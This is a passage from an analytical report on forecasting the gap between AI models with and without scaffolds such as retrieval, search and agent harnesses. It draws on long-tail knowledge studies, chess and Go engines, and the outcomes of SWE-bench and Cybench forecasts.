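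*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* estimates how large a model would have to be to manage without retrieval. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (*R*² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong earlier system that used retrieval. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵ parameters for "competitive" accuracy, about 6,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B. The paper also predicts only small gains from a fivefold increase in training data, and reports that different web collections cover much the same facts.

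### What later closed-book scores show

Closed-book scores have since risen quickly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions written to be hard for the models of the time. Both GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, errors and many of the easier items. GPT-4o scored 34.4% on these, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1% by December 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

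Haas and colleagues report that models with search and other tools score close to 100% on the same questions, though they don't give an exact figure. The best model's gap between its scores with and without tools therefore fell from about 45 points to less than 30 within the year. If the aided score stayed the same, the gap also fell by about 0.7 in log-odds. Aided scores can barely rise further, so the fixed and moving targets are nearly the same on this benchmark, and any closed-book progress now narrows the gap.

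Part of the longer trend is an artefact of how the questions were chosen. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, which exaggerates the gap between those models and newer ones. The comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro avoids this problem because neither model was used to select questions. Leaked questions could also inflate scores. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the benchmark's questions.

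*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) also reports both closed-book and search-aided scores, but on different questions. The closed-book questions have answers in Wikipedia, and the search questions often require several facts in sequence.

| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
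| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

Across the 15 models tested, closed-book scores range over 61 points and search scores over 24, so a model that recalls less, or tends not to guess, trails the others by much less when it can look things up. Subtracting one column from the other would not give a gap in this report's sense.

### Was the extrapolation wrong?

Li's data allow a rough test of the method behind Kandpal and colleagues' estimate. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the overall score rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the score on the second most obscure tier of questions rose by only 7.7 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of these models, scored 16.5% on that tier without thinking. A forecaster extending the tier's trend from there would have estimated that a score of 67% requires about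 6 × 10¹⁸ parameters, close to Kandpal and colleagues' figure for their own questions.

GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. OpenAI doesn't publish its size, but it can't be nearly that large. Li estimates from its overall score that it stores as much knowledge as an open model with 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

The line fails because accuracy on questions of a given obscurity follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. Accuracy stays low while the facts are too rare for the model to learn, then climbs steeply and levels off. A straight line fitted to the low part can match the data almost perfectly and still be wrong about the climb by a factor of hundreds of thousands. BLOOM was probably on the low part for the questions about rare facts in Natural Questions.

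Li assigned questions to the second most obscure tier because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them correctly and Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, did not. This selection lowers open models' scores on the tier and makes the later jump look larger. Thinking also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the tier from 16.5% to 46.4%, so part of what looked like missing knowledge was failed recall.

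The best models still score only 22% to 28% on the most obscure tier, partly through lucky guesses. These low scores are weak evidence for the pessimistic view, because the tier consists largely of questions that every reference model had missed, so scores had to start low. Anyone can build a similarly hard tier by collecting questions that current models can't answer.

### Do the new benchmarks test facts that rare?

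SimpleQA Verified's questions don't match the rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' study closely enough to settle the matter. That study calls a fact rare if fewer than 100 relevant documents appear in the model's own training text, and SimpleQA Verified doesn't include such counts. Its questions are obscure (one asks how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra in 2017–18), but every question in the original SimpleQA set has at least two source pages, many of them from popular encyclopedias. Other websites often copy encyclopedias, so a fact that looks obscure could have hundreds of mentions.

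Haas and colleagues also dropped 809 questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. Models may have had little chance to learn these facts. Dropping them hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a related measure, which went from 54.4% to 55.0%, but the effect could be larger for models whose developers followed the restrictions more strictly.

The FACTS questions cover less rare facts. Cheng and colleagues chose them to reflect what many users ask about, and all the answers are in Wikipedia. Li used web frequency to pick candidate questions but sorted them into tiers by which models could answer them, so the tiers measure how hard the questions are for models, not how often models saw the facts in training.

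Models are also trained on more text now. Kandpal and colleagues described models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. A fact with 50 relevant documents in BLOOM's training data may have far more in a current model's. Their line compares models of different sizes trained on the same data, so it could capture the effect of size correctly but miss gains from more data. A fair check would be to count relevant documents in the training data of a current model family that publishes it, then plot accuracy on the rare questions against model size again.

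The extrapolation was therefore much too pessimistic about how closed-book models would do on obscure questions, but it has not been tested on current models for facts with only a handful of mentions.

### Trading parameters for a search tool

Whether search helps more than extra parameters depends on how much knowledge those parameters add. Li tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for reasoning, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. Better training can evidently make a small model more skilled without letting it store many more facts.

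This makes the gain from search on obscure facts unlike the gains from sampling or planning, which developers have partly trained into models without making them larger. At 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a search tool that added 32 points on Li's questions would match a hundredfold increase. This is only a conversion, since Li did not test search. The result also depends heavily on the quality of the search and on how well the model uses it. In the earlier result from Toolformer, a model 25 times as large did better from memory than a small one did with Wikipedia search.

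*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on training a mixture-of-experts model, compares a smaller model with search to a larger one without it on the same short factual questions. The smaller model did substantially better. This single pair suggests that search can make up for model size, but it doesn't show how much size search can replace. Measuring that would require testing several model sizes, each with document stores of several sizes, on questions grouped by how often the relevant facts appeared in training.

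The same developers found that they could raise factual scores by training on web pages that answer benchmark questions. This fits with Li's flat trend, because a few thousand chosen facts take up almost none of a model's capacity. But a developer who targets the facts a benchmark covers can raise a closed-book score sharply without making the model larger, while the model's knowledge of everything else stays about the same.

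They want the model to store broad knowledge and look up rare and recent facts, because a model that knows a field writes better search queries. A forecaster can divide facts in a similar way. For stable facts that appear often in training text, closed-book models should keep catching up with models that use retrieval as total parameters and training text grow. For stable facts that appear rarely, progress will depend on whether developers can multiply the mentions, for example by rewriting scarce documents many times, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. For facts newer than the training data, such as this morning's exchange rate, the gap will remain however large the model becomes.

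## What do chess and Go show about networks with and without search?

In board games, "search" means looking ahead by trying out moves on a simulated board and calling a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. The software that does this is a scaffold, and researchers have rated networks with and without it for longer than they have studied language-model scaffolds. An "unaided" player does not look ahead. It either plays the network's preferred move after one forward pass, or has the network score every legal move, with one pass per move, and plays the best.

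### How search uses a network and trains it

These networks usually have two outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, and the value estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge where they lead. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average value of every move along the path. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the usual rule for choosing which move to follow, which is the one with the highest

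*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is its policy probability, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *c* is a constant (1.5 in Braun's engine). Suppose the search has visited a position 16 times. One move has *P* = 0.5, *n* = 11 and *Q* = 0.10, and another has *P* = 0.2, *n* = 2 and *Q* = 0.05. Their scores are 0.35 and 0.45, so the next simulation follows the second move, even though its policy probability is lower.

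This process can correct errors in the network's initial move probabilities. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. In one position, the network gave a move that delivered immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. They traced the mistake partly to features that overrated a pawn's defensive role. A search that tried the mating move would have immediately reached the end of the game and scored it as a win under the rules of chess.

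Training feeds what the search finds back into the network. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, played against itself and searched before every move. Its network then learned to predict how often the search had explored each move and who won the game. The improved network guided a stronger search, whose results became the next training targets. DeepMind (2017), which built the program, described it as its own teacher. This is distillation from a model with a scaffold into the model alone, except that the teacher improves along with the student.

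### AlphaGo Zero's two ratings

Elo ratings convert game results into a scale on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. They are therefore log-odds, with 400 points equal to ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Unlike benchmark scores, they have no ceiling as long as stronger opponents exist. But they depend on the group of opponents, so ratings from different groups are not directly comparable.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero with and without search after 40 days of training. The unaided version made one forward pass and played the most probable move. The other programs had five seconds per move:

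| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, unaided | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The unaided network came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, close enough for an expected score of about 37% against it. AlphaGo Fan had used search and 176 graphics processors. On a fixed target, then, two years of progress had almost made up for the loss of search. On the moving target, search still added 2,130 points to the same network, or 12.3 in log-odds. (That corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1, which nobody could measure in direct play. It comes from linking results among programs of intermediate strength.)

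Search produced all of this network's training games, so the unaided rating does not measure what a network could learn without any search. In the shorter first run, the search used 1,600 simulations per move.

### How much training replaces a search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training makes up for less search in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. He trained about 200 networks by the same self-play method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and tested some of the 9×9 networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

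For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute at playing time. This trade continued until the tree contained a single position. It gives a scale equivalent for search. Replacing a search that uses *s* times as much compute requires about

*s*^(log 10 / log 15) ≈ *s*^0.85

times the training compute. If the network stays the same size, doing without a 64-position tree takes about 34 times as much training, and doing without a 512-position tree takes about 200 times as much.

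Jones had expected search to be much less demanding than training, since it adds compute only when the player has to move. His explanation for the nearly equal exchange is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

The same trade-off between training and search may not hold in other games. Jones warns that such smooth results could be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple. His best players also matched perfect play on the 9×9 board, so search could improve play only up to a limit that networks without search could approach. Perfect play is much further away in chess and Go.

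*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) accurately extrapolated how one of Jones's networks improved with more search. The network stayed the same, so the extrapolation predicts the benefit of more search but not how much of that benefit later training will absorb. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a 13×13 Hex board, a trained network with search beat the same network without it in 81.1% to 99.6% of games. That is a lead of about 250 to 960 Elo points, so the value of search varies a lot even within Hex.

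### Distilling Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled the search of a separate program, the leading chess engine Stockfish 16, into transformers. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken about 8,900 days on one processor. They then trained the transformers to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after a given move. To choose a move, a transformer scores each legal move in a separate pass, which takes about 30 passes in a typical position.

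In a tournament among engines, the transformers earned Elo ratings of 2025 with 9 million parameters, 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. Stockfish earned 2711 with the same time limit it had when it served as their teacher. Memorization can't explain the transformers' strength, because nearly every game soon reaches positions absent from the training data.

The first 15-fold increase in network size added 234 points and the next doubling added 40, or about 198 and 134 points per tenfold increase. At those rates, a network would need to be 120 to 1,200 times as large as the biggest one to close the remaining 412-point gap. This is only a rough estimate because the ratings are uncertain. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale would close the gap at all.

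With the total number of parameters held fixed, a network with 8 layers solved 79.5% of a set of chess puzzles, one with 16 solved 81.3%, and one with 32 solved 79.5%. Any benefit from using extra layers to look further ahead ended at about 16 layers in this setup.

The largest network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. Ratings may not be comparable between the two groups, bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and humans often resign lost positions that the network might fail to win. In such positions, the network could fail to make progress because several moves all looked certain to win. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish confirm that the top moves were winning and then choose among them, so the network had some help.

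Ruoss and colleagues call a rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because almost all the evidence from play against humans comes from fast online games. Nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

### A better network under the same search

Leela Chess Zero's developers improved its play without search by changing the architecture. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, represented each square of the board as a token and let the network learn how squares relate. For example, a bishop's most important squares lie on its diagonals and may be far away. In small networks, this representation improved move prediction by slightly more than doubling the model size would have. Their 240-million-parameter network scored 2347 from a single pass, while Ruoss and colleagues'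 largest network scored 2299 and used about 30 times as much computation per move.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 191 million parameters that reached a rating of 2374 with one pass and 2466 with one pass per legal move. The size trend in the Stockfish experiment implies that a network would need roughly 650 million to 1 billion parameters to reach 2374, so a forecast based on size alone would have missed the improvement from architecture. The training data also differed, because it came from games an earlier Leela network played against itself using search.

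These ratings allow a rough comparison with AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. Ruoss and colleagues included AlphaZero and an older Leela network in their tournament:

| Network | One pass | Value network only | 400 simulations | Gap from one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | 693 |
| Older Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | 566 |

Monroe and colleagues report a rating of 2466 for a network without search, almost exactly what AlphaZero scored with 400 simulations. The ratings come from separate tournaments, but both used the 270-million-parameter Stockfish student at 2299 as the reference point. A network without search has therefore roughly caught up with an older network that had a modest search. But 400 simulations added 566 points to the older Leela network, which was already much stronger than AlphaZero's when neither used search.

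The moving gap shrank by 127 points in this comparison. In another experiment, Monroe and colleagues replaced an older Leela network of similar size with their new one, which raised the one-pass rating by 278 points. The same replacement raised the rating of the full engine with search by only 105 to 112 points, depending on the time allowed. This implies that the gap between the network and the full engine also narrowed, by about 170 points.

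One plausible reason is that search had already corrected some of the mistakes that the better network avoids. Another is that strong engines often draw, as they did in about half of these games, which keeps rating differences small. Neither result suggests that search has become unnecessary, and the versions of Leela that beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments still searched.

### From one pass to 100,000 searches

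Braun's engine shows how much the gap depends on the size of the search. He trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from random weights on a machine with eight graphics processors. The final run took two and a half days and cost $43.20 in rental. He then rated it against versions of Stockfish 13 with fixed search limits:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None, one pass | 1,658 | |
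| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

(These ratings are not comparable with those of Leela or the Stockfish students, because the opponents differ.)

The first 100 simulations supplied half of the total gain of 1,593 points. A future network could absorb that half and still benefit from a much larger search. Anyone forecasting when networks will "catch up with search" must therefore specify the number of simulations. The table may slightly understate the benefit of deep search, because Braun ran up to 16 simulations at once in the largest searches, which saves time but gives each simulation fewer earlier results to use.

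Search could not fully compensate for a weaker network. Braun distilled the engine into a student with about 470,000 parameters. With 100,000 searches per move, the student scored 2,873, slightly below the 2,925 that the full network reached with 1,000. In another test, a larger student trailed its teacher by 176 points when both had 25 searches and by 258 points when both had 250. More search increased the better network's lead in this test, whereas in Leela the lead was smaller with search than without. Whether search widens or narrows the gap between networks seems to depend on how strong the players already are and how deeply they search.

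### Is imitating a search the wrong goal?

Miłosz and colleagues argue that networks like Leela's learn the wrong task for playing without search. A search may explore a move often because it can work out the difficult continuation, but a player without search might do better with a simpler move. The training positions also come from games between players that search. A player without search makes different mistakes and reaches positions that are rare in those games. On-policy training is meant to fix the same mismatch in language models.

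The Leela network rated 2374 was trained further on games against itself, with one pass per position and no search. Training rewarded good moves based on game results and penalized the network for abandoning moves that the original policy favored. After 2,000 training steps, the best version's rating had risen by 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321.

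The argument is reasonable, but the gain is small compared with the hundreds of points that search adds. It is also the best result from several versions, so chance probably inflated it. The training was short, and a longer run might gain more. For now, the study gives little reason to think that a mismatched training goal accounts for most of the gap.

The training mostly fixed near misses. When the original network missed the right move in a puzzle but gave it a probability above 30%, the new version chose it about 41% of the time. It chose the right move in none of the 390 cases where that probability was below 5%. Reinforcement learning on language models often has a similar limit.

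Long forced sequences remained difficult. The original network solved 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Accuracy would fall somewhat even if every move were equally easy, because longer mates require more correct moves. But if the position after the correct first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2), compared with 99% for a mate in two by the same calculation. Trying out moves on a board should help most with this kind of task.

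Puzzle scores can also misrepresent overall strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. A team that measured internalization only by puzzles would have concluded that the network needed search less, even though it had become much worse at playing whole games without search.

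### What carries over to language models

Chess isolates the benefit of extra computation. The network's input includes the whole board and the rules never change, so search supplies no missing facts about the outside world. The chess record therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model can absorb the gains from web search or from reading a private code base.

Board-game search also has an exact simulator, so it can try a move, compute the resulting position, and undo the move without consequence. Proof checkers and programs with good tests come closest to this in language-model work. A scaffold that drafts an email to a customer can only predict the reply, and errors in those predictions would enter any training data it produced.

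A clear score matters just as much. Games normally end in a win, a draw or a loss, which gives training a reliable signal even when the network's own estimates are poor. That signal weakened in one of Braun's earlier runs. He left the late stages of long games out of the main training targets and searched less there, so that noisy positions from very long endings would not dominate the training data. The network became bad at finishing won games, so at the worst point 27% to 32% of games reached the length limit without a result. The program scored those games with a shallow search's estimate, and the next network trained on these estimates. Strength at finishing games recovered after he restored full searches and changed several other settings. The same problem is present from the start in language-model tasks that lack a reliable checker.

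Language models also choose each token from a large vocabulary, while a chess position has only about 30 legal moves. Miłosz and colleagues point out that their penalty requires the probability of every option at each step, which takes little computation for legal moves but much more for a vocabulary.

Unlike the chess and Go networks, a language model with a chain of thought can consider an option, reject it and try another within a single call. The networks had to choose a move in one pass, or one pass per legal move, and could not write down a line of play and revise it. The gaps in board games are therefore a better guide to what a language model will lose when it must answer immediately than when it can reason at length.

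## How well have past forecasts of the gap held up?

Scoring a forecast of the gap requires dated predictions for the model with and without the scaffold, and later results from similar tests. Two studies come close to providing these. A 2024 study predicted how much chain of thought would help stronger models, and its prediction held up fairly well over a few months. A February 2025 study predicted how well coding and hacking agents would do in January 2026. Its coding forecast was roughly right about the best agents but badly wrong about the gap.

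### Two curves for chain of thought

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined whether a technique that helps weak models will keep helping stronger ones. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In the unaided condition, the model answered immediately after a few worked examples. In the first aided condition, it wrote a chain of thought before answering. The second added self-consistency, a scaffold that samples five chains of thought and combines their answers, usually by majority vote.

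Curves for a single model family are unreliable because developers usually release only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues therefore pooled 77 open models from 21 families. They reduced each model's scores on standard tests, excluding GSM8K, to three measures of capability that together captured about 97% of the variation between models. They fitted an S-shaped curve of GSM8K accuracy against these measures for each condition. The gap between two conditions at any level of capability is the distance between their curves.

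To check the method, they fitted the curves to the 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, and used them to predict the performance of the other 30. The predictions closely matched the stronger models' performance in all three conditions, and were more accurate than predictions based on compute or parameter count.

All of those models already existed, so this tested the method but not whether anyone could use it to predict future models. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They judged the forecasts reasonable overall. The curve for immediate answers was "a bit off", though it still followed the general trend.

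The formulas make the forecast of the gap explicit. Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to reach the same capability, in units of 10²¹ operations. Then

log-odds of a correct immediate answer = 1.09*x* − 4.77  
log-odds with a chain of thought = 2.04*x* − 5.53

The gap in log-odds is therefore 0.95*x* − 0.76, which grows by almost 1 for every tenfold increase in equivalent compute:

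| Equivalent compute | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.5% | 16.7% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 times as much (Llama-2 70B) | 17.0% | 60.7% | 44 | 2.0 |
| 100 times as much | 37.9% | 92.2% | 54 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times as much | 64.5% | 98.9% | 34 | 3.9 |

According to these curves, stronger models do not absorb the gain from writing out a chain of thought. The gap in points eventually shrinks, but only because the score with a chain of thought nears its maximum. The score without one keeps rising too, and at 1,000 times the compute it passes a fixed target, the 60.7% that Llama-2 70B reaches with a chain of thought.

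The forecast gain from self-consistency over a single chain of thought is much smaller, about 5 points for Llama-2 70B and 2 points at 100 times the compute of Llama-2 7B.

A later result gives a small independent check. Kurtulush's Qwen-2.5-32B scored 93.8% on GSM8K with a chain of thought. The second formula converts that score into the model's equivalent compute, from which the first formula predicts a score of 41.0% for immediate answers. The actual score was 39.9%. This is one model, tested with different prompts, so the close match could be luck.

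The method was less reliable when it had less data. On AgentBench, a set of agent tasks, its predictions for the strongest fifth of models were somewhat low. Curves fitted to a single model family, either Qwen1.5 or OPT, extrapolated accurately on one task and poorly on another. Ruan and colleagues studied only simple prompting and basic scaffolds, and warn that their method does not account for leaked test questions.

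### From release dates to agent scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast the best agents, whose developers often don't publish the training compute. They started from release dates instead and predicted scores in two steps:

1. A straight line gives the Elo rating that the best model should have on a given date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one.
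2. An S-shaped curve converts that rating into a benchmark score.

The line uses only models that were the best of their time. The curve has more data because it uses every model with both a rating and a score. Ratings also remain usable after a benchmark saturates.

The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks, none of which involved agents. The models were sorted by release date into four groups. The method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when scores were predicted directly from dates. Replacing the Elo rating with a composite of benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but too few of the newest models had those scores. Some of the test windows were only two months long, much shorter than the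 period the forecast covers.

The agent forecasts covered low and high elicitation separately. The low forecast used 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. This scaffold is close to a minimal agent loop, so it serves as the unaided condition. The high forecast added the best publicly reported scores, which came from many scaffolds. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

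For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best. The gap would widen from 29 points to 33, or from 1.2 to 1.7 in log-odds.

### SWE-bench in January 2026

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, led the benchmark team's next full run. It solved 76.8% of the issues, and every model in the run used the same minimal loop, mini-SWE-agent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

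More elaborate scaffolds added little to the same model. Guo and colleagues list 77.6% for OpenHands and 80.9% for Anthropic's own scaffold. An agent from the software company Sonar, which can search code by symbol and tests its patches, did best with Opus 4.5. Codesota's *Sonar Foundation* page gives its score as 79.2%, dated 1 January 2026. Taking the last two as the best agents of the time gives this scorecard:

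| | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Best scaffold | 87% | 79.2% to 80.9% | 6 to 8 points too high |
| Gap in points | 33 | 2.4 to 4.1 | 29 to 31 points too wide |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.7 | 0.1 to 0.2 | about 1.5 too wide |

The error for the best scaffold was within the range the backtest suggested. The error for the simple scaffold was more than twice the typical error. One forecast was too high and the other too low, so the error in the forecast gap was the sum of the two.

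A gap this small would have been hard to forecast. If each prediction has a typical error of 9.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two predictions has a typical error of about 13 points (9.5 × √2), which is several times the actual gap.

The forecast dates were also more accurate for the best agents than for the simple scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, so that forecast was close. They expected the simple scaffold to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's SWE-bench page showed that ten models had passed 90% in mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier than forecast.

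### Which comparisons are like for like?

The comparison between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands uses the same model and benchmark, but different groups reported the runs and the settings may differ. Guo and colleagues note that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning. That 2.4-point difference is as large as Sonar's lead over mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's 80.9% is even harder to interpret because its scaffold is proprietary, and Guo and colleagues treat such scores only as an upper reference.

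The forecast's baseline is a bigger problem. Pimpale and colleagues used their own scaffold, and mini-SWE-agent may simply be a better one, even though it offers only a command line. There is some reason to suspect this. Guo and colleagues list 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a version of SWE-agent with shell and editing tools, compared with the 33% that Pimpale and colleagues obtained. (Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the tests may not have used the same one.)

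If the simple scaffold understated the model's ability by that much, the starting gap in late 2024 was closer to 13 points than 29. The difference between 33% and 49% is 0.67 in log-odds, and the forecast for the simple scaffold missed by 1.04. A weak baseline could therefore explain up to two-thirds of the miss, and faster progress than expected would explain the rest.

Even a simple scaffold can change over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for its SWE-bench runs, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI still calls the scaffold a simple loop, so a chart that combined the old and new results would seem to show unaided models improving, when part of the gain came from the upgrade. Epoch AI re-ran key models and shows only the new results by default.

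*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Its scaffold prompts the model to write its own tools as it works. On the 731 public tasks of the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.8% with this scaffold and 43.6% with SWE-agent. The difference is about 16 tasks, which could be chance. SWE-agent is not strictly a minimal loop, but the result suggests that gaps between coding scaffolds can be small even when scores are well below the ceiling.

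In some later tests by Vals AI, models scored higher in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop, than in full coding products. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a third product, Factory. But the mini-SWE-agent runs also cost more. Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 per issue in mini-SWE-agent and $0.67 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 cost $1.36 in mini-SWE-agent and $0.65 in Codex. The products may have scored lower because they saved money and time, rather than because they hindered the model.

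### The forecast for hacking tasks

Cybench has 40 professional-level security exercises from four competitions. Its main score is the share an agent solves without guidance through intermediate steps. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 55% with their simple scaffold and 66% with the best one. They thought the gap was smaller than on SWE-bench because developers had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench.

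Whether those forecasts were right depends on whose tests you use. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 55%, which equals the forecast for the simple scaffold. Opus 4.5 came out two months later and solved 89% in Anthropic's own tests, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. That is 23 points above the forecast for the best scaffold.

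Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 exercises, but this can't explain the difference. Even if Opus 4.5 had failed the other five, it would have solved about 78% of all 40, 12 points more than predicted.

Neither result measures the gap. The two scores come from different models, different sets of exercises and probably different scaffolds, so the difference between 55 and 89 doesn't show that the gap was three times as large as forecast. Scoring this part of the forecast fairly would require running one model from around January 2026 in both a simple and an elaborate scaffold on all 40 exercises.

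The forecast for when agents would reach 90% also looks too late. Pimpale and colleagues expected this around December 2026 with the best scaffolds and June 2027 with the simple one, but *Section 3* lists 100% for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. This comparison is less certain because *Section 3* lists the score as a success rate for single attempts, while AI World says the model had up to 30 tries. The score would also drop to 87.5%, below the 90% mark, if the model failed the five omitted exercises. Still, Mythos Preview solved every exercise in the subset on its first attempt, and Anthropic had by then stopped treating Cybench as a useful measure of progress.

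### The UK AI Security Institute's series

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the gap on SWE-bench rather than forecasting it. It plots the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop over time, alongside the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by each date.

The two lines were furthest apart in late 2024, when scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the best agent scored 62.2%, as Pimpale and colleagues report, the simple loop would have scored 22% if the gap was 40 points, or 44% if the increase was relative. Their own simple scaffold scored 33%, halfway between the two.

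The most recent results in the series, which covers models up to October 2025, showed signs that the gap was narrowing. The Institute could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, scores were nearing the ceiling, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the latest models. The Opus 4.5 results make the ceiling an unlikely explanation for the small gap in early 2026, because almost a quarter of the issues remained unsolved and the gap was also small in log-odds.

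The Institute also found that the newest models run in a simple loop had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. A forecaster who treated this as a rule would have been right about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 52.8% of the issues when run in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 62.2% for the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent.

Opus 4.5 may have been the first exception to the rule. It scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, above the 73.2% that Guo and colleagues list as Opus 4's highest score in any scaffold. But Sonnet 4.5 came out between those two models, and Guo and colleagues list no scaffolded score for it. The rule had clearly stopped working by April 2026, when Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent beat Opus 4.5's best scores.

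### How long aided scores stood

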